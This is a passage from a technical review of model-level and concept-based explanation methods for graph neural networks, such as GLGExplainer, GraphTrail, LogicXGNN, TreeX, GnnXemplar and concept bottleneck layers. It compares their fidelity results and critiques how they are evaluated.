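where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.01 and 4 from a piece. The fractions are about 101 and 1.25, and the softmax turns them into shares of 99% and 1%. GLGExplainer then rounds the largest share to 1 and the rest to 0. In an experiment without this rounding, the logic network still imitated the GNN well, but the formulas read from it did not.

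The second GNN, the prototypes and the logic network all train together on one loss:

$$L=L_{\text{surr}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_{g}\lVert p_j-h(g)\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{g}\min_{j}\lVert p_j-h(g)\rVert^2$$

D is the set of pieces and h(g) is the embedding of piece g. The first term penalises disagreement with the GNN's predictions. The second keeps every prototype close to at least one piece, and the third keeps every piece close to at least one prototype. The loss does not use the true labels, so a good formula should reproduce the GNN's mistakes too.

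To extract the formula for a class, GLGExplainer lists each combination of concepts in the data with the logic network's prediction. It turns every combination predicted as that class into a clause that joins the concepts with "and", negating the absent ones. It then joins the clauses with "or". A combination that never occurs in the data gets no clause.

### The formulas and a mistake they exposed

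Azzolin and colleagues built a dataset, BAMultiShapes, in which no single motif decides the label. It contains 1,000 random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. Graphs with exactly two different motifs belong to class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three belong to class 0. The researchers also used Mutagenicity and a set of hospital contact networks, where the task is to predict whether the person at the centre is a doctor or a nurse.

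| Dataset | Prototypes | Fidelity | Accuracy of formulas | Accuracy of GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Fidelity here is the share of test graphs on which the logic network and the GNN predict the same class, so higher is better. Formula accuracy is how often the formulas agree with the true labels. Neither score measures how often the formulas agree with the GNN, although a formula read from 0s and 1s should rarely differ from the logic network it came from.

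For Mutagenicity, one prototype stood for NO₂ and the other for everything else, and the formula reduces to "mutagenic if NO₂ is present". With only these two concepts, it cannot represent amino groups or distinguish a nitro group on a ring from one elsewhere. In the hospital data, the formulas linked nurses with contacts among nurses and patients, and doctors mostly with contacts among doctors.

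The BAMultiShapes formula for class 1 has nine clauses, which amount to "at least two different motifs". Unlike the rule behind the labels, it puts graphs with all three motifs in class 1. Azzolin and colleagues found that the GNN misclassified every training graph with all three motifs. The formula had captured a mistake that did not affect test accuracy, because the test set contained no such graphs.

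This result is a little weaker because GLGExplainer had learned a mixed prototype for pieces that contain two or more motifs, and a formula that uses this prototype cannot easily treat three motifs differently from two. However, the GNN's predictions influence how the prototypes form, so a GNN that handled the exception correctly might have led to separate prototypes.

### Errors from the local explainer

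GLGExplainer can combine only what PGExplainer highlights. If PGExplainer leaves out the rings, no formula can include them, even if the GNN requires a nitro group attached to a ring. If it highlights arbitrary edges, the pieces from both classes look alike and the logic network can't tell the classes apart. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that fidelity could be used to measure the quality of the local explanations.

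The Mutagenicity result shows how much the local explanations matter. In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) found that, for this dataset, the public PGExplainer code discards training molecules without NO₂ or NH₂. PGExplainer had therefore learned only from molecules with the motifs that researchers expected it to find. With all the molecules included, GLGExplainer's fidelity was 0.62 instead of 0.81. On BAMultiShapes, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues obtained 0.48 instead of 0.96, and could not reproduce the original local explanations despite extensive tuning.

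They used different types of GNN from the original study, which could account for part of the gap. But *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the original type, a graph convolutional network, and also measured 62.2% on Mutagenicity and 57.5% on BAMultiShapes. GLGExplainer's creators told Geng and colleagues that they too had struggled to reproduce results consistently, because of "high stochasticity" in training. Geng and colleagues describe their figures as close to the original ones, which is hard to reconcile with their 57.5% on BAMultiShapes against the original 96%.

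The clusters of local explanations can also be too mixed to interpret. In one run on MUTAG, five random subgraphs from the same cluster included four different structures. GLGExplainer displays one subgraph per cluster, so the formula may appear to describe a structure that most of the cluster lacks. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues tested this by replacing each cluster with its displayed subgraph and searching for exact matches in the test graphs. Fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.48 to zero on BAMultiShapes.

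### GraphTrail takes concepts from the network's computation

GraphTrail does not use a local explainer. It starts from the fact that an L-layer GNN computes a node's embedding from a computation tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on for L levels. Nodes can appear more than once because messages also travel back along an edge. Two nodes with identical computation trees get identical embeddings.

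GraphTrail uses the distinct computation trees in a dataset as its candidate concepts. A graph with n nodes has at most n of these trees, but its number of subgraphs can grow exponentially with n.

The method ranks the trees by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team. For tree i in the set C of all trees, it is

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]$$

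V(S) measures how well the GNN predicts the true labels when it pools only the embeddings whose trees are in S. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct classes, so values closer to zero are better. Suppose there are two trees, and V is −0.69 with neither in S, −0.30 with the first, −0.60 with the second and −0.10 with both. The first tree adds 0.39 on its own and 0.50 when the second is already in S, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.445. The second tree's Shapley value is 0.145. GraphTrail estimates these values from a sample of subsets because trying all of them would take too long.

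An evolutionary search then builds formulas from the highest-ranked trees. It starts with random formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones, and favours those that are short and agree with the GNN. Here fidelity is the share of test graphs on which the formula matches the GNN's prediction:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 | 0.82 |
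| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 (activity against cancer) | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The ranking contributes a lot to GraphTrail's fidelity, which dropped to 0.55 on Mutagenicity when trees were chosen at random. GraphTrail's formula for Mutagenicity also covered more than the presence of NO₂. Chemists have described eight general substructures that identify 75% of the mutagens in the dataset. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues count six of them in the formula, although two of the six appear only as fragments that could be extended into the full group. On BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail found the house and the grid but did not fully recover the rule.

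GraphTrail's formulas, like GLGExplainer's, record whether a concept is present but not how many times it occurs. Such a rule could not express "two or more nitro groups", which may be what separates the classes in the original MUTAG.

### LogicXGNN tests the rule that the user reads

GraphTrail calculates fidelity from computation trees but shows the user subgraphs. Geng and colleagues found that converting the trees into subgraphs can ruin the explanation. A bug in GraphTrail's code, which its creators acknowledge, attaches atom types to the wrong nodes and produces impossible molecules. On BBBP, a dataset about whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, none of the displayed subgraphs was a valid chemical fragment. On Mutagenicity, Geng and colleagues report that 61.9% were valid in their table but that none were in their introduction.

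They therefore propose data-grounded fidelity, which evaluates a formula by looking for its displayed concepts in each test graph:

$$Fid_D=\frac{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(G)=y(G)\big]}{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}}$$

Here y(G) is the GNN's prediction, ŷ(G) is the formula's prediction, and the weights w give small classes a fair share of the total. A higher score is better. A graph counts as a failure if the formulas for both classes apply to it or if neither does.

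Their own method, LogicXGNN, describes each node by two things: the shape of its neighbourhood, and whether certain numbers in its embedding exceed a threshold. Each combination that occurs in the data is a predicate, a property that a graph either has or lacks. In their worked example, a one-layer GNN classifies five small graphs perfectly using embeddings of two numbers. LogicXGNN then proceeds as follows:

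1. A decision tree trained on the graph embeddings finds that the first number, with a threshold of 0.18, is enough to predict the GNN's output.
2. LogicXGNN applies the same threshold to every node and combines the result with the shape of the node's neighbourhood. Six predicates occur.
3. A second decision tree finds that one predicate, p₃, decides the class. Its shape is a node with two neighbours, so the rule becomes "class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours".
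4. If two predicates share a shape, a further decision tree finds the input features that separate them. In the example, p₁ requires a central node of type A and p₂ one of type B.

Geng and colleagues compared the methods in both ways, giving these percentages:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
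| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | No rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's 50.0% on BBBP is uninformative. It produced a rule for only one class, and the rule's impossible subgraphs never matched, so every molecule was assigned to the other class. All molecules in that other class were therefore classified correctly, and all the rest incorrectly.

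The comparison favours LogicXGNN in one respect, because its predicates count as present if either a stored subgraph matches or the learned feature rule applies, whereas the other two methods must match one subgraph per concept exactly. LogicXGNN is also much faster, taking about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity against more than five hours for GraphTrail. It finished on three large collections of social networks where the other two methods exceeded a 12-hour limit. Its fidelity there was 87.4% for Reddit threads but only 59.7% for Twitch users, not far above the score from always giving the same answer.

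Unlike GLGExplainer, LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the GNN classified correctly, so it could miss a systematic error such as the one on graphs with all three motifs. Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN fully recovered the BAMultiShapes rule, but they write that rule as "house and wheel, or house and grid, or wheel and grid". A graph with all three motifs also satisfies this rule, although its true label is class 0.

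### TreeX adds rules up to class scores

A formula that returns only "mutagenic" or "harmless" does not show how much each part contributes. TreeX, from *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025), is designed to reproduce the GNN's logits, the raw class scores it converts into probabilities.

TreeX clusters the node embeddings within each graph, then clusters the results across the dataset to obtain shared concepts. It displays each concept as the edges that appear in many of the clustered nodes' neighbourhoods. TreeX then learns rules in which every requirement can have alternatives, such as "(nitro or amino) and ring". It builds an embedding eᵣ for each rule r from the embeddings of the rule's concepts, with a minus sign for concepts that must be absent.

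For a new graph, TreeX replaces the GNN's pooling step with a weighted sum of these rule embeddings and passes the result to the GNN's original final layers φ:

$$\hat o=\phi\Big(\sum_r w_r\,z_r\,e_r\Big)$$

The value zᵣ measures how fully the graph satisfies rule r. Training adjusts the weights wᵣ until the output ô is close to the GNN's logits. Suppose two rules contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the final layer computes the mutagenic score as the first number minus half the second. The score is 1, but it would be 2 without the second rule, so that rule counts against "mutagenic".

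Lu and colleagues measure how close the two sets of class probabilities are:

$$\text{APF}=1-\frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{G\in D}\lVert p^{\text{GNN}}_G-p^{\text{rule}}_G\rVert_1$$

D is the test set, and a perfect score is 1. If the GNN gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the rules give 0.7 and 0.3, the score for that graph is 0.8. TreeX achieved 97.2% on BA-2Motifs, 80.0% on BAMultiShapes, 79.3% on Mutagenicity and 75.5% on NCI1.

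Combining concepts into rules improved TreeX's score. In an ablation that weighted concepts individually without combining them, the score fell to 55.6% on BAMultiShapes and 67.8% on Mutagenicity. Removing negation, which lets rules refer to absent concepts, raised the average error in the Mutagenicity logits from 1.23 to 6.68.

TreeX and LogicXGNN predict about equally well. TreeX's predicted class matched the GNN's on 89.0% of test graphs in BAMultiShapes, 80.4% in Mutagenicity and 74.2% in NCI1, compared with 82.7%, 81.4% and 73.8% for LogicXGNN. Lu and colleagues took LogicXGNN's figures from its paper and treat their own score as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity. But TreeX recognises concepts in a new graph by clustering embeddings, not by searching for the subgraphs it displays, so its score does not measure what Geng and colleagues set out to test.

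### GnnXemplar writes rules for nodes in large graphs

Exact subgraphs work reasonably well for molecules, which have few atom types and many repeated groups. But in a citation network, two papers almost never have identical words and neighbours. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains predictions on such networks through exemplars, nodes that each represent many others of the same predicted class.

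GnnXemplar finds each node's k nearest neighbours in embedding space. A node covers all the nodes that have it among their nearest neighbours. The method looks for a small set of nodes, called exemplars, that together cover as many nodes as possible. It repeatedly picks the node that adds the most new coverage. If node a covers nodes 1 to 4, b covers 1 to 3 and c covers 5 and 6, it picks a and then c, because b would add nothing. This procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

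A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function that returns true or false. It works from summaries of nodes inside and outside the exemplar's group, including their features and the classes the GNN predicts for their neighbours. GnnXemplar runs the function, gives the language model the nodes the function got wrong, and repeats until the function is accurate enough or the attempts run out. The language model then translates the code into plain language. For example, the rule for "neural networks" papers in a version of the Cora citation network refers to neighbours in the same class and to terms such as "backpropagation".

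Fidelity in this comparison is again the share of test nodes on which the rule matches the GNN. "Neuron method" is the approach of Xuanyuan and colleagues, which describes single neurons:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | Neuron method | GnnXemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | No formula | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Citeseer | No formula | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| WikiCS | Out of memory | Out of memory | 0.78 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Out of memory | Out of memory | 0.84 |
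| Amazon-ratings | No formula | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Questions | Out of memory | Out of memory | 0.92 |
| Minesweeper | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

GLGExplainer returned no formula on six of the eight datasets, either because its logic network could not imitate the GNN or because the formula extraction failed. On Minesweeper, which has two classes, it did worse than random guessing. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues conclude that it is brittle on noisy, irregular graphs, but it also scored only 0.30 on BA-Shapes, which has clean, repeated motifs. Their set-up may be partly responsible, because GLGExplainer classifies whole graphs and they had to cut out each node's neighbourhood and treat it as a separate graph.

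GnnXemplar's own scores also need some caution, because its rules can use the GNN's predictions for neighbouring nodes, which share much of the node's input. A rule such as "most neighbours are predicted to be class 3" may forecast the GNN's prediction for a node well without identifying the features that led the GNN to predict class 3.

The researchers also showed 60 people the same explanations as text and as subgraphs. The participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The study did not test whether they understood the network better.

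### Does the rule describe the network?

The same objection applies to all these formulas. They describe a surrogate, a simpler model that the explainer trains to imitate the GNN. The surrogate can reach the same answers as the GNN for different reasons, and sometimes its answers differ. At a fidelity of 0.81, the rule disagrees with the GNN on almost one prediction in five.

A rule can also have high fidelity without capturing anything specific to the GNN. In GLGExplainer's Mutagenicity experiment, the GNN had a test accuracy of 0.86. A classifier that always predicted the true label, built without access to the GNN, would therefore match the GNN's predictions on 86% of the test molecules, more than GLGExplainer's logic network did.

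A surrogate model can behave differently from the GNN it imitates. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) trained a decision-tree model based on first-order logic to imitate GNNs. When that logic could express the true rule behind the labels, they found that the surrogate was more accurate than the GNN. This is useful for building a better classifier, but a surrogate that corrects the GNN's mistakes does not explain why the GNN made them.

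Even perfect agreement with the GNN would not identify a single rule. A GNN that uses only the connections between nodes, for instance, computes the same embeddings for the nodes of a triangle and a hexagon, because every node in both has two neighbours, each with two neighbours of its own. A rule about triangles and a rule about hexagons can therefore correspond to the same computation tree. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one such subgraph for another leaves GraphTrail's fidelity unchanged.

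Some surrogates have reproduced the GNN's errors, which is the best evidence that they model the GNN and not just the labels. GLGExplainer's formula for three motifs is one example. GnnXemplar produced another on Questions, a dataset of users of a question-and-answer site. Inactive users there connect mainly to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for the inactive class described inactive neighbours. When Armgaan, Jain and colleagues looked at the GNN's predictions, they found that it had labelled the neighbours inactive too, so the rule matched the predictions but not the data.

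Overall, LogicXGNN's rules matched the GNN's predictions on NCI1 73.8% of the time but the true labels only 63.6% of the time. On BBBP, the figures were 85.3% and 78.1%.

Another response is to build the surrogate from parts of the GNN. LogicXGNN takes its thresholds from the GNN's embeddings, and TreeX keeps the message-passing layers and the final layers unchanged. This brings the surrogate closer to the GNN, but TreeX still differs because it replaces the pooling step between those layers. Lu and colleagues found that removing TreeX's most important rules lowers the score of the predicted class, and therefore call the rules "functional units". But they removed the rules from TreeX and measured TreeX's output, so the experiment does not show that the GNN depends on the same patterns.

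GLGExplainer's failures on node classification illustrate the objection, but they also show that a poor surrogate can be easy to spot, since no one would mistake an empty formula for an explanation. A formula with a fidelity of 0.8 is riskier because it looks like a complete account, and its errors may be concentrated in the cases the user cares about.

### Proving part of the explanation

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) starts from abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a factual explanation consisting of a minimal set of inputs that provably guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take.

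They obtain the proof by choosing a simple model. A simplified graph convolution (SGC) drops the nonlinear functions between layers, so each feature of each nearby node adds a fixed amount to each class score. Let δ be the amount that one feature adds to the predicted class's lead over a rival class. If the explanation S keeps some features and the others may disappear, the smallest possible lead is

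$$\text{margin}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\min(0,\delta_i)$$

In the worst case, every helpful feature outside S vanishes and every harmful one stays. Suppose four features contribute 3, 2, 1 and −2.5. Keeping only the first guarantees a lead of 0.5, so it is a complete abductive explanation. Keeping the second and third also guarantees 0.5, and neither is enough alone, so they form another. The algorithm tries to delete the features one at a time, and the order it tries them in determines which explanation it returns. The guarantee covers removing existing features but not adding new ones.

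To get global rules, Cavalcante and Rocha record which features appear in each node's explanation and how many hops away they are. A decision tree then learns to predict the SGC's output from this record. They compared the resulting rules with LogicXGNN's on the same models, using the share of test nodes on which the rules match the SGC:

| Dataset | Abductive rules: fidelity | Number of rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Number of rules |
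|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The fidelity is higher partly because an abductive explanation contains features that support the class the SGC has already predicted, so the decision tree's input includes information about that class. To apply one of these rules to a new node, the user must first run the SGC and compute the node's explanation.

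The individual explanations can also be long, with a median of 32 features on Cora and 292 on PubMed. Cavalcante and Rocha note that the proof covers only these individual explanations, not the global rules. To explain other GNNs, they plan to first train an SGC to imitate the original network, which would bring back a surrogate.

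## Networks trained to predict through concepts

Some researchers build the explanation into the network itself, so it needs no surrogate. The network first converts a graph into concepts and then predicts the label from them. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers call such networks concept bottleneck models. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) describes these models as using concepts that people define in advance and can edit when using the model. Most graph versions learn their concepts from the data instead.

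Such an explanation covers only the network that contains the concept layer. Suppose a company already screens compounds with an ordinary GNN. Training a concept version on the same data produces a second network with its own weights, which may rely on different patterns even if it is equally accurate. The concepts help explain the second network's predictions, but the company still needs a post-hoc method to explain the first's.

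### The Concept Encoder Module

In their 2022 paper, Magister and colleagues introduced the Concept Encoder Module, which fits on top of any GNN. It takes each node's final embedding hᵢ, a list of m numbers, and turns it into soft concept values between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde q_{iu}=\frac{e^{h_{iu}}}{\sum_v e^{h_{iv}}},\qquad q_{iu}=\frac{\tilde q_{iu}}{\max_v \tilde q_{iv}+\epsilon}$$

The first step turns the embedding into shares that add up to 1, and the second divides them by the largest share (ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero). Rounding each value at 0.5 gives a binary code, and nodes with the same code belong to the same concept. For example, the embedding (−1.2, 2.3) becomes (0.03, 1), with code (0, 1), and (2.2, 1.8) becomes (1, 0.67), with code (1, 1). The user sets only m, which limits the number of possible codes, and training determines how many concepts the network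 uses. With k-means, the user must choose the exact number.

A second small network, called a Logic Explained Network, predicts the label from the soft values. To label a whole graph, it uses the average of these values over all nodes. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to a few concepts per class, so a short logical formula can be extracted. In BA-Shapes, the formula for "middle of a house" is "a middle node on the side of the connecting edge, or a middle node on the far side". GCExplainer had found the same distinction by clustering but could not show how the network used it. The formula indicates that both concepts lead to the same label.

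Magister and colleagues report that their concept-based networks were about as accurate as ordinary GNNs with the same number of layers, and about 8 percentage points more accurate on Tree-Cycles. On the artificial datasets, the formulas predicted at least 90% of the labels correctly.

A user can also correct the concept assigned to a node. Suppose the network gives a node the soft values (0.21, 0.93) and misclassifies it. The node's code is (0, 1), which the user has labelled "grid node" after studying the drawings. The user sees from the node's surroundings that it belongs to a circle and replaces the values with (1, 1), the code for "circle node". The Logic Explained Network then computes a new prediction. Such corrections raised test accuracy to 100% on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, fewer than ten corrections raised it by up to 10 percentage points.

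These gains depend on someone knowing the right concept. In the artificial datasets, that is nearly the same as knowing the label, since a node in a circle belongs to the "circle" class. It would also be useful to test the effect of setting concepts to incorrect values, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does for image models, and measure how much accuracy falls. A small fall suggests that the prediction partly bypasses the concepts.

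In the Concept Encoder Module, the label depends on the soft values, but the drawings and formulas use the rounded codes, so information missing from the displayed concepts can affect the label. For example, two nodes with values of (0.51, 1) and (0.99, 1) have the same code, so the user sees one concept, but the network can give them different labels.

### A weight for every concept

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, choose the concepts before training. Their candidates are subtrees like GraphTrail's computation trees, and they keep the ones whose frequency is most informative about the label. Each graph then gets a target score for each concept. If subtree j occurs nⱼ times, the score is

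$$c_j=\frac{n_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all subtrees of the same height. A molecule that contains three subtrees 3, 4 and 0 times gets scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A GNN learns to predict these scores, and a linear layer multiplies each predicted score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Training reduces the errors in both the concept scores and the labels, and a penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A second version of the method replaces the counts with subtree embeddings from a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

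The model outputs a label and a numerical contribution from every concept, which logical formulas don't provide. On DHFR, a dataset of compounds tested against the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase, concept 20 has a weight of 0.384 for class 0 and −0.011 for class 1. A score of 0.6 for this concept therefore adds 0.23 to class 0 and subtracts 0.01 from class 1. Niu and colleagues traced concept 20 to a purine ring and concept 42 to a pteridine ring, both of which occur in known inhibitors of the enzyme.

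The Transformer version was more accurate than an ordinary graph isomorphism network (GIN), the type of GNN it is built on, on all ten datasets. Niu and colleagues also tried it with randomly selected concepts on four of them:

| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | Selected concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| COX2 (molecules) | 81.6% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| DHFR | 82.6% | 86.1% | 85.7% |
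| IMDB-Multi (film genres) | 50.9% | 53.1% | 53.0% |

Random concepts kept most of the improvement, so the accuracy is not good evidence that the selected concepts are the right ones. One possible reason is that the label error also trains the GNN that predicts the scores, so a score can carry information about the label that has little to do with its subtree.

Niu and colleagues also tested the concepts on two datasets where the correct substructures are known. Their method scored 91.2% and 83.6% for separating the correct nodes from the rest, against 80.5% and 75.3% for the best competitor. But the test only involves selecting the two most informative subtrees and marking where they occur, which requires no trained network. The results therefore show that the selected subtrees capture relevant patterns in the data, but not that the GNN relies on them.

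The interventions are more informative about the network. Editing the concept scores of misclassified DHFR molecules corrected 12 of them and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. In the Transformer version, Niu and colleagues changed the weights of concept 20, the purine ring, to −0.037 for class 0 and 0.410 for class 1, which made the ring evidence for class 1 instead of class 0. This corrected 11 molecules and introduced 6 new errors, raising accuracy from 86.1% to 86.8%. Since reversing the ring's role slightly improved accuracy, the original weight may not reflect a fact about purines.

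Niu and colleagues report that changing the weights of both ring concepts corrected 15 molecules and introduced 8 errors. In their figures, the separate edits corrected 11 and 8 molecules, 19 in total, but they write that the combined edit did better than the sum of the separate ones and take this as evidence that the concepts work in combination.

### Concepts for parts of a graph

The Subgraph Concept Network, which Magister and colleagues introduced in 2026 to avoid the blurring caused by pooling, keeps the parts of a graph separate for longer:

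1. Message passing produces an embedding for each node, which the network converts into a node concept as in the Concept Encoder Module.
2. The network softly assigns the nodes to K subgraphs. Extra training penalties encourage it to group connected nodes and to use all K subgraphs.
3. It processes the graph K more times, each time giving more weight to the nodes of one subgraph, and pools the results into K subgraph concepts.
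4. A small network gives each subgraph an importance score between 0 and 1. The K scores together form the graph concept, from which the last layer predicts the label.

The network reached 80.5% accuracy on Mutagenicity and 91.2% on Reddit-Binary, compared with 78.8% and 90.5% for a simpler concept network that averages all nodes. The largest gain was on Grid-House, from 80.4% to 89.5%, where the task is to distinguish graphs with a grid or a house from graphs with both. Magister and colleagues did not include an ordinary GNN in the comparison, so these figures don't show how the concept layers affect accuracy.

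The subgraph concepts contain little information about the label. On the Grid dataset, where the task is to detect a grid, a decision tree that used all of a graph's subgraph concepts was right 61.6% of the time. Adding the importance scores raised this to 97.6%. On Mutagenicity, adding them raised accuracy from 56.6% to 76.7%. The scores may depend on small differences between embeddings that the concepts do not capture.

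The importance scores are also hard to interpret. In one Grid-House example, the network put the grid and the house in a single subgraph and scored it 0.76, but the three subgraphs of the random base graph scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Magister and colleagues note that the design does not ensure that a high score means a subgraph is important, because the last layer can use low scores just as well.

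### Message passing on concepts

The Concept Graph Convolution, by Magister and Liò, produces concepts at every layer. Each layer takes two lists of numbers per node, an ordinary embedding and a soft concept vector, and mixes them into one message. It then adds up the messages from neighbouring nodes and converts the result into new concept values. The weight of the message between nodes i and j is

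$$w_{ij}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde A_{ij}+\gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here Ã is the normalised matrix of an ordinary graph convolution, α is an attention weight computed from the two nodes' concepts, and γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A "pure" version drops the ordinary embedding and passes on only concepts.

Magister and Liò compared both versions with a graph convolutional network (GCN), to which they added a softmax step so that they could extract concepts from it. The last column gives the accuracy of the ordinary networks in the GCExplainer study:

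| Dataset | Concept convolution | Pure version | GCN with softmax | GCExplainer's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| BA-Community | 69.6% | 82.7% | 70.6% | At least 95.2% |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 95.5% |
| Tree-Grid | 99.4% | 99.2% | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4% | 77.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6% | 84.8% | 73.0% | 89.9% |

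Magister and Liò conclude that the concept layers match standard ones. But their baseline looks weak, perhaps because of the added softmax. GCExplainer's networks did better than either concept version on BA-Community and on both real datasets. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using concepts may reduce accuracy somewhat.

The attention weights can also mislead. In one BA-Shapes example, a node at the bottom of a house gave weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to two neighbours in the house and only 0.18 to one in the base graph. Attention had little influence on the messages in that layer, where γ was 0.10, even though these weights look sensible. All three neighbours also had the same displayed concept. Since attention depends only on the soft concept values, the different weights must have come from differences within that concept.

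### Do built-in explanations reflect the computation?

A built-in explanation is faithful if it shows what the network's prediction depends on. Researchers have mostly studied this in self-explainable GNNs that select a subgraph and pass it to a classifier, or that compare the input with learned examples called prototypes. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, gave an early warning. They fed networks only their own explanation and measured

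$$\text{Fid}^-=\big|\mathbf{1}[\hat y=y]-\mathbf{1}[\hat y^{E}=y]\big|$$

where y is the true label, ŷ the prediction for the whole graph and ŷᴱ the prediction for the explanation alone. The average is the share of graphs on which the prediction changes between correct and incorrect, so lower is better. As a baseline, they used random subgraphs of the same size. For one prototype network, a version of PIGNN, the results were:

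| Dataset | Network's own explanation | Random subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The network classified every test graph in BA-2Motifs correctly, yet its explanations were less sufficient than random subgraphs. Removing the explanations affected only 1% of predictions, while removing random subgraphs affected 50%. The experiments were small, and some scores varied widely between runs. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such a network may be faithful to its prototypes but lose that faithfulness when it translates them into a subgraph. A concept network could also lose faithfulness when it illustrates a concept by drawing a node's whole neighbourhood. The choice of measure matters too. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable,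 and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

### Trivial explanations and prime implicants

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, analyzed which explanations minimize the training loss of several popular designs. If the network is perfectly accurate and either keeps or drops each edge, the loss is lowest when it selects the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction on its own. They call this subgraph a trivial explanation.

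A prime implicant explanation has to meet a stricter condition. The prediction must stay the same for the selected subgraph R and for every graph between R and the full input G:

$$g(R')=g(G)\quad\text{for all } R\subseteq R'\subseteq G$$

No smaller part of R may have this property. The abductive explanations in the previous section follow the same idea.

Two classifiers both label a triangle "yes". The first does so for any graph with at least one edge, and the second for any graph with no isolated node. A single edge is a trivial explanation for both, so the user cannot tell the classifiers apart from that explanation. The single edge is also a prime implicant for the first classifier, because adding more of the triangle never removes the edge. The second classifier's prime implicant needs two edges, which together touch all three nodes, because adding the third node to a single edge without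 its other edges creates an isolated node.

The two kinds of explanation match when a positive label depends only on whether a motif is present. If a classifier labels a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group, the group is the smallest sufficient subgraph and also guarantees the label, because adding atoms cannot remove it. But for a molecule labelled harmless, any single atom is a trivial explanation, since one atom contains no nitro group.

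Prime implicants take a lot of computation to find and can be very large. Azzolin and colleagues instead pair a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear model of the node features. In one test, a graph was positive if it had a cycle and at least two red nodes. The GNN learned to detect the cycle, and the linear model counted the red nodes. Accuracy was 100%, and removing either part reduced it to 50–60%.

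### Explanations that only encode the answer

Trivial explanations at least contain enough for the classifier to repeat its prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that this can be true of an explanation that has nothing to do with the task. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is 1 if there are more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant. A self-explainable GNN can solve the task as follows:

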